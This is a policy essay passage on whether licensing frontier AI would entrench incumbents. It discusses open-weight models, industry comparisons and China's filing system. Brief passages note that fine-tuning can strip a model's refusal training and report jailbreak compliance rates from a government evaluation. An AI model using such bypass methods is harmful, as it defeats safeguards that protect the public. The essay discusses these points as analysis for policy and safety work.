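Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace the compute threshold with an entity threshold, a test of the company's size. In their sample wording, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to spend that much this year. It would cover Birch, if Birch spread its $4 billion evenly over three years, but not Cedar, which is the reverse of how the FRONTIER Act ranks them. Because the test includes planned spending, a rich newcomer would know whether the law covered it before it trained a model.

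One argument against regulating models one at a time is that the regulator could miss many of the dangers at a frontier company, because they don't come from the properties of a single model. A spy might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep models under control. Two models that are safe separately might also be dangerous together, such as a highly capable agent and a weaker model that knows unpublished details about making biological weapons.

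An entity threshold also avoids arguments about when an altered model becomes a new one. Drug regulators can approve products individually because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but an AI developer can change its model every week. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare the developer to a bank, where a failure in the company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. American law often regulates banks by size.

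A spending test, if set high enough, exempts small developers even when cheaper computing lets them buy more operations. Officials can also track a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do.

A large company might try to avoid the test by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the tactic would be easy to spot in such a small industry. The FRONTIER Act, SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act all count affiliates, so a startup bought by a larger company would also move up to that company's tier.

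The serious weakness of exempting small companies is that one of them might build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, a law for the largest developers would still be necessary but probably not enough. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else. They suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty. California's SB 53 likewise includes a finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

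An entity threshold therefore helps competition most when only frontier models are dangerous. A license would then apply to Dogwood and perhaps Birch, and smaller rivals would have an advantage over them until they grew past the threshold, although customers might trust a licensed model more. Ng and Andreessen predict nearly the opposite. If a company like Alder can also build a model that could kill thousands of people, a legislator has to choose between exempting it, which defeats the purpose of the license, and covering it, which brings back the 20 percent burden.

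Requiring a license for any model with a dangerous ability, whatever the developer's size, would be hard to apply because nobody yet agrees on how to measure many of these abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that such a rule would also reward a developer for not looking for them. The government could instead screen every model above a low compute threshold within a few days, at taxpayers' expense. F and the wait would then both be close to zero for most small developers, and only developers whose models failed the screening would need a full review. The government would need far more people who can test AI models than it had in 2026.

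## Whether open-weight developers could hold a license

A developer of open-weight models might be unable to meet the terms of a license even if it had the money to pay for every audit and wait out every delay. Licensing rules are usually written for developers that can see how people use their models, change a safeguard overnight and switch a model off. A developer that has published its weights can do these things only for copies running on its own servers.

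### Which conditions it could meet

| Typical license condition | Could an open-weight developer meet it? |
|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Yes |
| Publish a safety plan and a report on the model | Yes |
| Protect the weights from theft | Until it publishes them |
| Report serious incidents | Only those it hears about |
| Check who the users are and watch for misuse | Only on its own service |
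| Repair a safeguard that fails | It can publish a better version, but can't make anyone install it |
| Get a new review after a major modification | For its own changes, but not for other people's |
| Withdraw the model if the agency revokes the license | No |

Testing before release is the easiest condition to meet, but an open model needs a harder test because examiners have to judge what other people could turn it into. Examiners can test a closed model together with the filters its developer runs around it. But anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters off, or fine-tune it on examples of the answers it used to refuse, which can undo the training that made it refuse them.

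An agency could partly solve the problem of withdrawing an open model by regulating the companies that host it. Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI run open models for customers, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. These hosts could monitor use and stop offering a dangerous model. These measures would affect many ordinary businesses, but not an attacker with a copy on a private machine.

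The wording of a license condition can decide whether open release is legal. An open-weight developer could at least comply with a review before release, like the one in Gottheimer's bill. But if the shutdown system in Jayapal's charter had to reach every copy, the charter would in effect ban open weights.

### Howard's argument against controlling models

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that controlling models would itself be dangerous. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models, possibly enforced through licenses. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

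His argument begins with the fact that a frontier model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen. Nobody can make a pen that can't write a blackmail note. The only way to guarantee that people won't misuse a model is to keep it from them and offer a narrow service, such as ChatGPT, instead. Requiring models to be safe therefore means restricting who may have them.

People with the full model can do much more than customers of the service. They can retrain it, study how it works and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows. Howard expects that if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, everyone who wants power will seek full access. Large companies and governments could train their own models, which he estimated would cost around $100 million. Criminals could steal the weights or bribe an employee. Ambitious people could seek jobs at AI companies or on the licensing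 board, which might become the most powerful group in the world.

Everyone else would have only the narrow service and would be less able to defend themselves. Howard would rather give the best models to everyone, including experts in cybersecurity and biological weapons, because he thinks most people would use them to create and protect. He would regulate risky uses of AI, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure equipment such as DNA printers. He wrote that securing every DNA printer would be a big job, but much smaller than restricting the world's computers.

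Andreessen's case against licensing relies on the danger of AI being speculative, but Howard's doesn't. Howard expects that if AI progress stalls, licensing would cause some regulatory capture, which he thinks society could live with. He is mainly concerned with the scenario in which AI becomes extremely powerful, which is the one licensing is meant for.

In October 2023, LeCun and Ng signed a much shorter joint statement that made a similar argument. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, coordinated it just before an international AI safety summit in Britain. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but they thought that public access and scrutiny make technology safer and that rushed regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition.

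Howard also claimed that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But the break-in at Hugging Face began during an internal test, so his claim is hard to accept as a reason to regulate only released products. Publishing weights also doesn't give everyone equal power, because large models need expensive chips. In August 2026 Amodei argued that open weights merely shift power to whoever has the most computing capacity (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

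Howard conceded that an open model can never offer the same safety guarantees as a closed one, even with identical training, because anyone can fine-tune it. An agency also could not recall an open model if it later learned that the model can help make a pathogen. New techniques may make a model more capable than it was when examiners tested it. A cautious agency would therefore want a wider margin of safety for open models.

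### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports followed that American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* (2026) cited a Politico report in which anonymous sources said the White House had not seriously considered an outright ban. Both sides of the dispute also explained what other restrictions they would accept.

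The Little Tech Association, a new trade group, wrote to the Trump administration on 22 July on behalf of nearly 200 startups and small technology companies. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) called this the first time that Silicon Valley's small companies had organized against its giants. The small companies argued that losing access to foreign models would entrench incumbents and act as a tax on intelligence, according to Exame's *Imposto sobre IA* (2026). They cited a survey of founders connected to Y Combinator, a startup investor, in which almost half of the companies that responded ran most of their live operations on open-weight models. Exame noted that nobody had independently verified the figure.

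The startups also proposed that American developers be free to publish weights unless the government could show that publication created a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. This conflicts with licensing because it would move the burden of proof from the developer to the government.

Twenty-five companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Mozilla and Andreessen's firm, published an open letter on 24 July (Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). They admitted that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organizations had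 signed, including Amazon, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but Anthropic had not.

Amodei replied on 27 July, in a post on Anthropic's website, that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He called for tighter limits on selling chips to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation of American models. He also wanted mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He didn't say what would happen to a model that failed, but if the law barred its release, the testing would amount to a deployment license.

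Both sides had money at stake. The State of AI pointed out that Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and that Microsoft hosts both open and closed models. AI Central reported that Palantir was working with Nvidia on custom open-weight models for government agencies. It also observed that Amodei's proposals suited Anthropic. Limits on chips and distillation protect Anthropic's investment in training.

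Investors have similar interests. Andreessen's firm, a16z, has written that billions of dollars are going into businesses with an open approach to AI. Its chief legal officer, Ramaswamy, had earlier accused large technology companies of seeking licensing rules that would largely cut out competitors. Suhail Doshi, a startup founder in the Little Tech Association, told Politico that a ban would close hundreds of companies at once and "would be great for Anthropic".

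Meta's position is more complicated. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. But Meta had kept the weights of Muse Spark private that spring, and the research group Epoch AI scored it only a few points below the best model at the time. Meta may still have wanted the freedom to publish the weights of other models, or to weaken competitors by helping open models spread.

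The signatures of OpenAI and Google are weak evidence against the charge that incumbents want to suppress open models, because signing committed the companies to very little. A company can oppose "premature" restrictions now and still support a license later, when it no longer considers one premature.

### Whether open models help defenders

The July letter argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face relied on an open Chinese model after the July break-in, which supports this argument.

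An open model can help attackers in the same way. In October 2026, a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* showed that GLM-5.3, another open Chinese model, could write working attacks on six releases of Firefox. The researchers gave it security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and each attack cost roughly $1,000. Mozilla could respond by delivering its fixes faster.

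Defenders have less time to respond to biological attacks than to software attacks. Amodei worries that a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defense would take years even in the best case. Howard's plan to secure DNA printers would help only if attackers needed equipment that governments could control. The case for open weights is therefore weaker for pathogens than for software, which defenders can often repair quickly.

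### Whether an equal test has equal effects

Amodei's proposal would apply the same requirement to open and closed models, but they could still get different results. Suppose an agency rejects any model that helps with more than 5 percent of test requests about biological weapons, and two equally capable models would each help with 60 percent without safeguards. The developer of the closed model adds filters that reduce this to 2 percent, so that model passes. The open-weight developer can add the same filters, but a careful examiner would remove them before testing, as an attacker would, and the model would fail because it would again help with 60 percent.

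This may be the right result, because the open model is easier to misuse. But it would still protect the incumbents that sell closed models, whatever the agency intended.

The agency would be unfair to open models if it assumed that closed developers' safeguards always worked. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 evaluation in which CAISI, the federal testing center, used common jailbreaks (tricks for bypassing a model's guardrails). DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, and American reference models complied with 8 percent. Even the American rate would exceed the limit in the example. A fair examiner would also consider how likely it was that someone would steal a closed model's weights.

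In the same evaluation, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so openness alone does not explain the difference. A developer can therefore publish a model with good safeguards, although someone could still retrain it later.

Developers might also be able to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights they publish. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training methods that could make open models safer. If a model had never learned how to make a pathogen, fine-tuning could recover much less, and an attacker would need to supply the missing knowledge. An open-weight developer could then pass the same test without controlling anyone's copy of the model.

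### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many benchmark results. In October 2025 it had estimated a gap of about three months, but a difference that small doesn't establish that the gap is growing.

The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's latest figure for cyber capabilities, from 16 October 2026, was six to seven months. The Manhattan Institute reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025.

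A lag of four months gives closed developers little time to charge high prices for a new ability. After that, many hosts can offer a similarly capable open model, and competition pushes the price toward the cost of computing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualized revenue. Open models seem to put real pressure on incumbents, although some customers will always pay for the best model.

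A license wouldn't necessarily reduce competition from open models. If every model had to wait 60 days for review, open models would lag closed ones by the same amount as before. But if open models above a certain capability kept failing the danger test, the best legal open model would stop improving while closed models continued to improve. The lag would grow from four months to 16 after a year. Open models would still keep prices down for simple work, such as summarizing documents, but incumbents would face less competition for work that needed a newer model.

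A license based only on training compute might not cover open models at all. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about a seventeenth of a 10^26 threshold, yet the model scored within two points of GPT-5. Developers of open models like this one would not need a license, while the incumbents they compete with would.

### Chinese developers and an American license

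Many of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5 percent. An American agency would have little power over a company that published its weights in China, and anyone can copy weights across a border at almost no cost.

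The agency would have to decide what to do about a Chinese model that had skipped the test. If it let American businesses use the model, the license would burden American developers but not their Chinese competitors. If it didn't, the license would work as a ban on that model. As Amodei has explained, such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, but it would protect American AI companies from competition.

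He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to some cooperation because biological weapons would endanger it too. Without an agreement, American developers of open models could lose the most. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalizing open weights would favor closed systems in the United States and let other countries take the lead in open models.

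Domestic licensing would also prevent less harm if an equally dangerous Chinese model were already available, because attackers could download that one instead. An agency could compare each new open model with the most dangerous one already published, and refuse a license only if the new model would add to the danger. American open-weight developers could then match their Chinese competitors, though they could not be the first to release a model with a new dangerous ability.

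### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes giving leading AI companies protection from antitrust law on the condition that they release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models.

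A company could decline this deal and carry on as before, so it isn't a license. But it partly answers the cartel charge. The antitrust waiver that Amodei requested would let competitors cooperate on safety, and this version would give the public a new source of competition in return.

Timing the releases would be difficult. The institute wants the released models to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property, and it admits that few models may qualify. If open models are four months behind the frontier, an American release would have to be less than about four months old to beat them. A model that new would still be earning its developer money. Open models are also six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, so publishing a four-month-old model with its cyber abilities intact could give attackers those abilities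 two or three months sooner.

Congress would also need to decide what happens when a model fails its evaluation. If the company kept its antitrust protection without publishing anything, the public would get nothing in return, so the company should have to publish a weaker model instead or lose the protection.

Startups that build applications would gain from a steady supply of American models. Smaller developers of open-weight models, such as Mistral and Reflection, might suffer because they would have to compete with free models from companies like OpenAI and Google. Congress could offset some of this harm by helping independent developers pay for computing. The signatories of the July letter also requested such help for startups and researchers.

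## What licensing did to competition in other industries

Between 1958 and 1978, anyone who wanted to start an airline flying between American states needed permission from two agencies. The agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checked that the planes and crews were safe. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided whether the public needed another airline, and it could reject a well-funded applicant even if the FAA had found it safe.

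The Board used its license to limit the number of competitors. A license with that purpose protects existing companies even when honest officials apply it well. A license that tests safety doesn't limit the number of competitors, though it can still keep some out if the test is too expensive, slow or unfair. An agency can work on those problems without giving up the test.

Most proposals to license frontier AI would test safety. In 2023, Altman proposed requiring models to pass specific tests, and Gottheimer's bill would have reviewers look for abilities that help with cyberattacks or weapons. Neither would make a license depend on whether the country needs another AI company. *Certified Safe* (2024) lays out a detailed licensing system that copies the FAA's method of certifying aircraft. A developer would need authorization before a large training run, and could release the model only after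 experiments showed that it met a list of requirements.

Two other plans are harder to classify. Jayapal's charter sets safety conditions, but a company worth $1 billion or more would also need Congress's approval, which Congress could refuse for any reason, including a preference for existing companies. The Sanders–Casar bill would halt all development above its threshold until a review process was running. If companies could keep selling their existing models, the halt would protect them from new rivals while it lasted.

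### Airlines

When federal regulation of airlines began in 1938, the 16 existing airlines kept their routes. The Civil Aeronautics Board then refused nearly a hundred petitions from companies that wanted to join them, and never approved a new trunk airline (a large long-distance carrier). In a Townhall column, Erickson cites this record as a warning about federal approval of AI models.

Passengers paid higher fares because airlines faced too little competition. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that domestic fares were as much as 50 to 100 percent higher than they would have been without the Civil Aeronautics Board. On that estimate, a $60 ticket would otherwise have cost $30 to $40. Jordan's earlier research had compared airlines regulated by the Board with airlines that flew only within California, which the Board did not regulate. California's busy routes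 between large cities were cheap to serve, so passengers elsewhere might have saved less.

The Civil Aeronautics Board began to give airlines more freedom over discounts and new routes in 1975, and the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed the limits on entry and prices, according to TRB's *Ensuring Competitive Pricing of Commercial Aviation*. New airlines soon appeared, but many didn't last. People Express, one of the best known, stopped flying in 1986 under pressure from the big carriers, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Deregulation and Its Consequences*. After decades of mergers, four airlines carried most domestic passengers. One of them, Southwest, had started by flying only within Texas, so the Board did not regulate it.

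Airline deregulation was a rough experiment on two kinds of license. Congress abolished the licenses that limited entry to the market but kept those that required airlines to meet safety standards. New airlines then started flying, although each still had to satisfy the FAA, so the safety requirements had not been the main obstacle. The Civil Aeronautics Board's history is therefore a strong argument against letting officials decide how many AI companies there should be, but a weak one against testing models.

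Safety certification may do more to protect the companies that make planes. Boeing and Airbus build nearly all large airliners, and certifying a new type takes thousands of hours of test flights. Designing the plane costs billions of dollars before any test, so certification can't be the only reason there are so few manufacturers. But it does favor established ones, because they can have a new version approved as an amendment to an old certificate. Boeing's 737 MAX, approved in 2017, used a certificate from the 1960s. An AI agency that examined only what had changed since a developer's last model would give incumbents a similar advantage.

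### Drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a closer comparison, because it reviews products for safety and economists have studied what its rules did to small companies. After more than 100 people died in 1937 from a liquid medicine that contained a chemical used in antifreeze, Congress passed a law in 1938 that required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but let them start selling it if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. In 1962, after the sleeping pill thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the review period to 180 days, required proof that a drug worked, and made companies wait for the FDA's approval. Gottheimer's bill, which lets a developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline, resembles the 1938 law more than the 1962 one.

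In 1973, Peltzman published the best-known study of the 1962 amendments. Companies had introduced about 40 new drug compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the years before 1962 to model how the number of new drugs depended on the market for prescriptions, and his model predicted that without the amendments the number would have stayed near 40. He concluded that patients lost much more from drugs they never got than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescription drugs.

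Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962. Thalidomide would also have made companies and doctors more careful under any law, and some of the missing drugs might have been useless or close copies of existing ones. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the other causes had the same effect in both countries, the amendments are the most likely cause of the remaining twofold fall. Peltzman probably attributed too much of the decline to the law, but it still seems to have had a large effect.

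Thomas (1990) found that FDA regulation devastated the research productivity of smaller American drug companies. Larger companies' research suffered moderately, but they more than made up for it with extra sales because they faced less competition. This is the best evidence from any of these industries that a license meant to test safety can leave incumbents better off. A fall in the number of new drugs wouldn't show that by itself, since the law could have hurt large and small companies alike.

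An approval process can favor large companies even if nobody at the agency intends it to. *Certified Safe* cites research suggesting that companies with many products get faster approvals and face a lighter burden of evidence. A reviewer who has handled twenty applications from one company knows how far to trust its data, but a new company has no record. *Certified Safe* still calls the burden on small companies and entrants a "shallow challenge" that the government could solve with subsidies and closer guidance. That seems too optimistic, because a subsidy can help a new company pay for its application but can't give it a long record with the reviewer.

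The FDA's median review time for a new drug also fell, from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. In 1984, Congress let in more competitors without dropping the safety test by allowing the maker of a generic drug to rely on the original company's trials if it shows that its copy delivers the same drug in the same way. Generics now fill about nine in ten American prescriptions. An AI agency could similarly let a startup that adapts a licensed model reuse the original developer's test results, though the startup would have to repeat the tests whose results fine-tuning might change.

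Small biotechnology companies now discover many new drugs, but they often sell the drug, or the whole company, to a large manufacturer before the final trials. If AI were licensed, startups might similarly keep producing good ideas that Google or OpenAI end up selling.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power, Graham's favorite comparison, looks like the worst case for competition. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no construction of new power reactors between 1978 and 2012. *Certified Safe* says approval rules stifled the industry, but adds in a note that it is unclear how much of the decline the rules explain, since growth in electricity generation also stalled. Power companies ordered reactors in the early 1970s because they expected demand to keep growing quickly. When growth slowed and interest rates rose, they canceled dozens of orders, many before the 1979 accident at Three Mile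 Island led to stricter rules.

Construction costs rose too. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. But regulation probably caused some of the indirect costs, since builders sometimes had to redo work when the rules changed. We therefore can't tell from the study exactly how much of the increase licensing caused.

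Two later projects show that companies can get through licensing and still struggle. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia received their license for two new reactors in 2012 but finished them only in 2023 and 2024, at more than twice the original cost estimate. NuScale, a newcomer that designs small reactors, said it had spent over $500 million developing its application. Its design was approved in 2023, but its first project was canceled that November because the electricity would have been too expensive. The license was a serious barrier, since few startups could raise $500 million for an application, but removing the requirement would not have made NuScale's electricity cheap.

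Many states also require a power company to show that the public needs a new plant, a test like the one the Civil Aeronautics Board applied to airlines. This is another reason not to attribute the shortage of new reactors to safety licensing alone.

An AI agency could avoid one of the industry's problems by settling its requirements early. *Certified Safe* instead proposes that the regulator and the developer write the list of requirements during training, so an entrant could spend $1 billion on a training run before it knew exactly what it had to prove.

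### Banks

More than 100 new banks opened in the United States in a typical year before the 2008 financial crisis. From 2009 to 2013, only seven opened. Many bankers blamed the rules that followed the crisis, including the Dodd-Frank Act, which Andreessen cites.

Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested this explanation in 2014. They used several decades of data to estimate how the number of new banks depended on interest rates and the economy, and calculated that at least 75 percent of the fall in new banks would have happened without any change in regulation. A bank earns much of its income from the gap between the interest it charges borrowers and the interest it pays depositors, and very low interest rates narrow that gap.

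Interest rates had almost never been as low as they were after 2008, so the model was based on little data from such conditions. In 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also extended the period of stricter supervision for new banks from three years to seven. Because this coincided with the collapse in interest rates, the two effects are hard to separate. By 2023 the seven-year rule was gone and the Federal Reserve had raised its main rate above 5 percent, yet fewer than 20 new banks opened that year, so low rates evidently weren't the whole explanation. Regulation may not account for the rest, because by then companies could also offer banking services through an existing bank.

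The seven-year rule applied only to new banks. An AI agency might also be tempted to watch unfamiliar developers more closely, for good reasons, while relaxing its checks on those it knew.

### Compliance costs and the EU's data-protection law

Small banks also spend a larger share of their budgets on complying with rules than larger ones do. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analyzed a 2015 survey of community banks and found that compliance took up 8.7 percent of operating costs other than interest at banks with less than $100 million in assets, and 2.9 percent at those with $1 billion to $10 billion. These are the banks' own estimates, but fixed costs would produce this pattern.

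Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic found a different pattern across the whole American economy. They used data on employees' occupations from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of wages that employers spent on complying with regulations. It was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones. Many laws exempt small businesses, which may be part of the reason. If AI licensing worked the same way, the heaviest relative burden would fall on medium-sized developers that had just crossed a threshold, the companies most likely to challenge OpenAI or Google.

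Compliance rules can make a digital market more concentrated even without a license requirement, as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows. Since May 2018 it has restricted what companies may do with personal data, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 websites used. One week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share.

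*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites this result as a sign that smaller businesses are increasingly disadvantaged. But Johnson and his coauthors found that the overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Their study is better evidence of a sudden shock than of lasting entrenchment.

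Research on mobile apps is also mixed. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared Android apps in the United Kingdom before and after the law and found no large effect on how tracking software was distributed. A few companies dominated the market in both periods. But Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps and estimated that the law drove about a third of them out of Google's store and halved the number of new apps. Some of these may have been apps that made money by misusing data, which the law was meant to discourage. Either way, a law can deter newcomers without changing the market shares of the top companies.

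The GDPR also created a market for services that help websites comply. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) found that fewer than 20 companies managed visitors' consent for websites before the law. One of them, Iubenda, served more than 40 percent of the websites that used such a service. New competitors quickly reduced its lead, including Cookiebot, which had 16.1 percent of the market by the end of 2020. Licensing AI could likewise attract new testing companies, which would shorten developers' wait.

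Data rules can also help competition. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) suggests requiring large companies to keep certain data separate so that they couldn't use it to train new models.

### China's registration system

China has had something close to a deployment license for AI since August 2023. A company must file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. The rules refer to services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, but in practice they cover every AI service open to the public, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026). *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that they do not cover internal research and use, so a company can train a model without permission.

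Officials call the process "filing", but a company that skips it may be unable to launch its service, or may face a fine. The main steps are:

1. The company tests its own model against a national standard. The 2024 draft listed 31 risks and required at least 2,000 test questions, as Bit Wise, in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, explains. The model had to refuse more than 95 percent of the questions it was supposed to refuse.
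2. It submits its test questions, a list of blocked keywords and its rules for the workers who label training data.
3. Local officials consult with the company and run their own tests, often over several rounds.
4. If they are satisfied, the service receives a filing number. The company has to repeat the assessment after an important update.

The company must separately file its algorithm with the central regulator, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. An app that merely uses a model already on file goes through a simpler local registration.

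By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and another 955 apps or functions had completed local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Full filings rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025), and to 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 497 services completed the full filing in the first ten months of 2026, or about 50 a month.

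Other evidence suggests that newcomers can get through the filing process. In February 2026, officials in Beijing said they had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Pi and colleagues studied the separate algorithm registry, which held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organizations in November 2025. About 76 percent of the organizations had only one entry, and the five with the most, led by Tencent and ByteDance, together held less than 2 percent of all entries. DeepSeek first appeared in the registry in June 2024, seven months before the launch that made it famous.

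None of this proves that the barriers are low. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that the official figures count neither models nor companies. The regulator publishes only approvals, so the lists don't show how many applicants it rejected or how many gave up. Some local governments also pay companies to register. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per algorithm, which offsets a small company's costs and encourages it to file products it might not have filed otherwise.

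The test is mostly about politics. Bit Wise found that the draft standard checked most strictly for political content, such as material that threatens "national unity and social stability". An earlier technical document had told developers, without giving details, to pay attention to long-term dangers, including models that copy themselves or help make biological weapons. The draft left that instruction out.

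Blocking forbidden topics is fairly routine. Companies can filter what users type and what the model answers, and NetEase, a Chinese technology company, sells services that help them comply. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, by contrast, requires scarce experts, and a developer may not know how to fix a model that fails. China's experience shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services a year before release without stopping newcomers, but it is much weaker evidence of how many newcomers would pass a test for catastrophic risk or what that test would cost them.

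*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes China's filing system as a foundation for preparing for AI emergencies, since officials already examine models before release. If officials added serious tests for biological weapons or loss of control, the number of approvals in the following year would be far better evidence about how licensing affects competition than the 1,245 approvals so far.

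### How far each case applies to AI

The airline case applies least to a safety license, and foreign competition in AI makes it even less applicable. Foreign airlines can't carry passengers between American cities, so the Civil Aeronautics Board was able to keep fares high for decades. American AI companies have Chinese rivals whose models anyone can download. A license could protect American AI companies as much as the Board protected airlines only if the government also kept foreign models out. The case is more relevant to the joint slowdown that Amodei wants, because the Board could approve agreements between airlines and exempt those agreements from antitrust law.

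Drug licensing is the most relevant of the older cases, but AI differs from drugs in two ways. An AI review could be much shorter, because many tests of a model take days or weeks, while clinical trials can take as long as a decade. But a delay of the same length would matter more, because an AI model quickly falls behind, while a drug can stay valuable for many years. An 11-month review, which is good by the FDA's standards, would use up most or all of the time that a new model leads its rivals.

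The cost of training a model to a given capability also changes much faster than the cost of developing a drug. As training gets cheaper, a test with a fixed price soon becomes a larger share of an entrant's costs. *Certified Safe* cites estimates that better algorithms and cheaper computing would together halve the cost of a given capability every six months. At that rate, a model that cost $150 million to train would cost about $600,000 four years later. An agency could make the test cheaper for familiar capabilities, as Congress did for generic drugs.

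At the frontier, by contrast, costs are rising. The same report cites projections of $1 billion for a single model by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032. The nuclear and banking cases are more useful here, mainly as warnings that the effects of a license are hard to separate from other causes. If Congress passed a licensing law and no new frontier developer appeared for five years, critics would blame the license and supporters would blame the price of chips. Economists were better able to isolate the effects of regulation on drugs and airlines because they could compare companies under the rules with companies outside them, in Britain for drugs and in California for airlines. For AI, the natural comparison would be with a country that had capable developers, similar access to chips and no licensing requirement.

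## Who would issue the licenses, and whether that body could stay independent

The Civil Aeronautics Board openly protected existing airlines by refusing to admit new ones. An agency that licensed AI models could favor incumbents unintentionally, even if no one took a bribe.

### Capture without corruption

Dean Ball's paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* traces much regulatory capture to everyday contact between officials and the companies they regulate. In a technical field, the companies know far more than the agency does, so officials find it hard not to defer to them. If an agency wants to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, for example, the developer built the model, probably wrote some of the tests, and employs many of the people who can interpret the results. Accepting the developer's conclusion is easier for an official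 than rejecting it, because the official has to explain a rejection.

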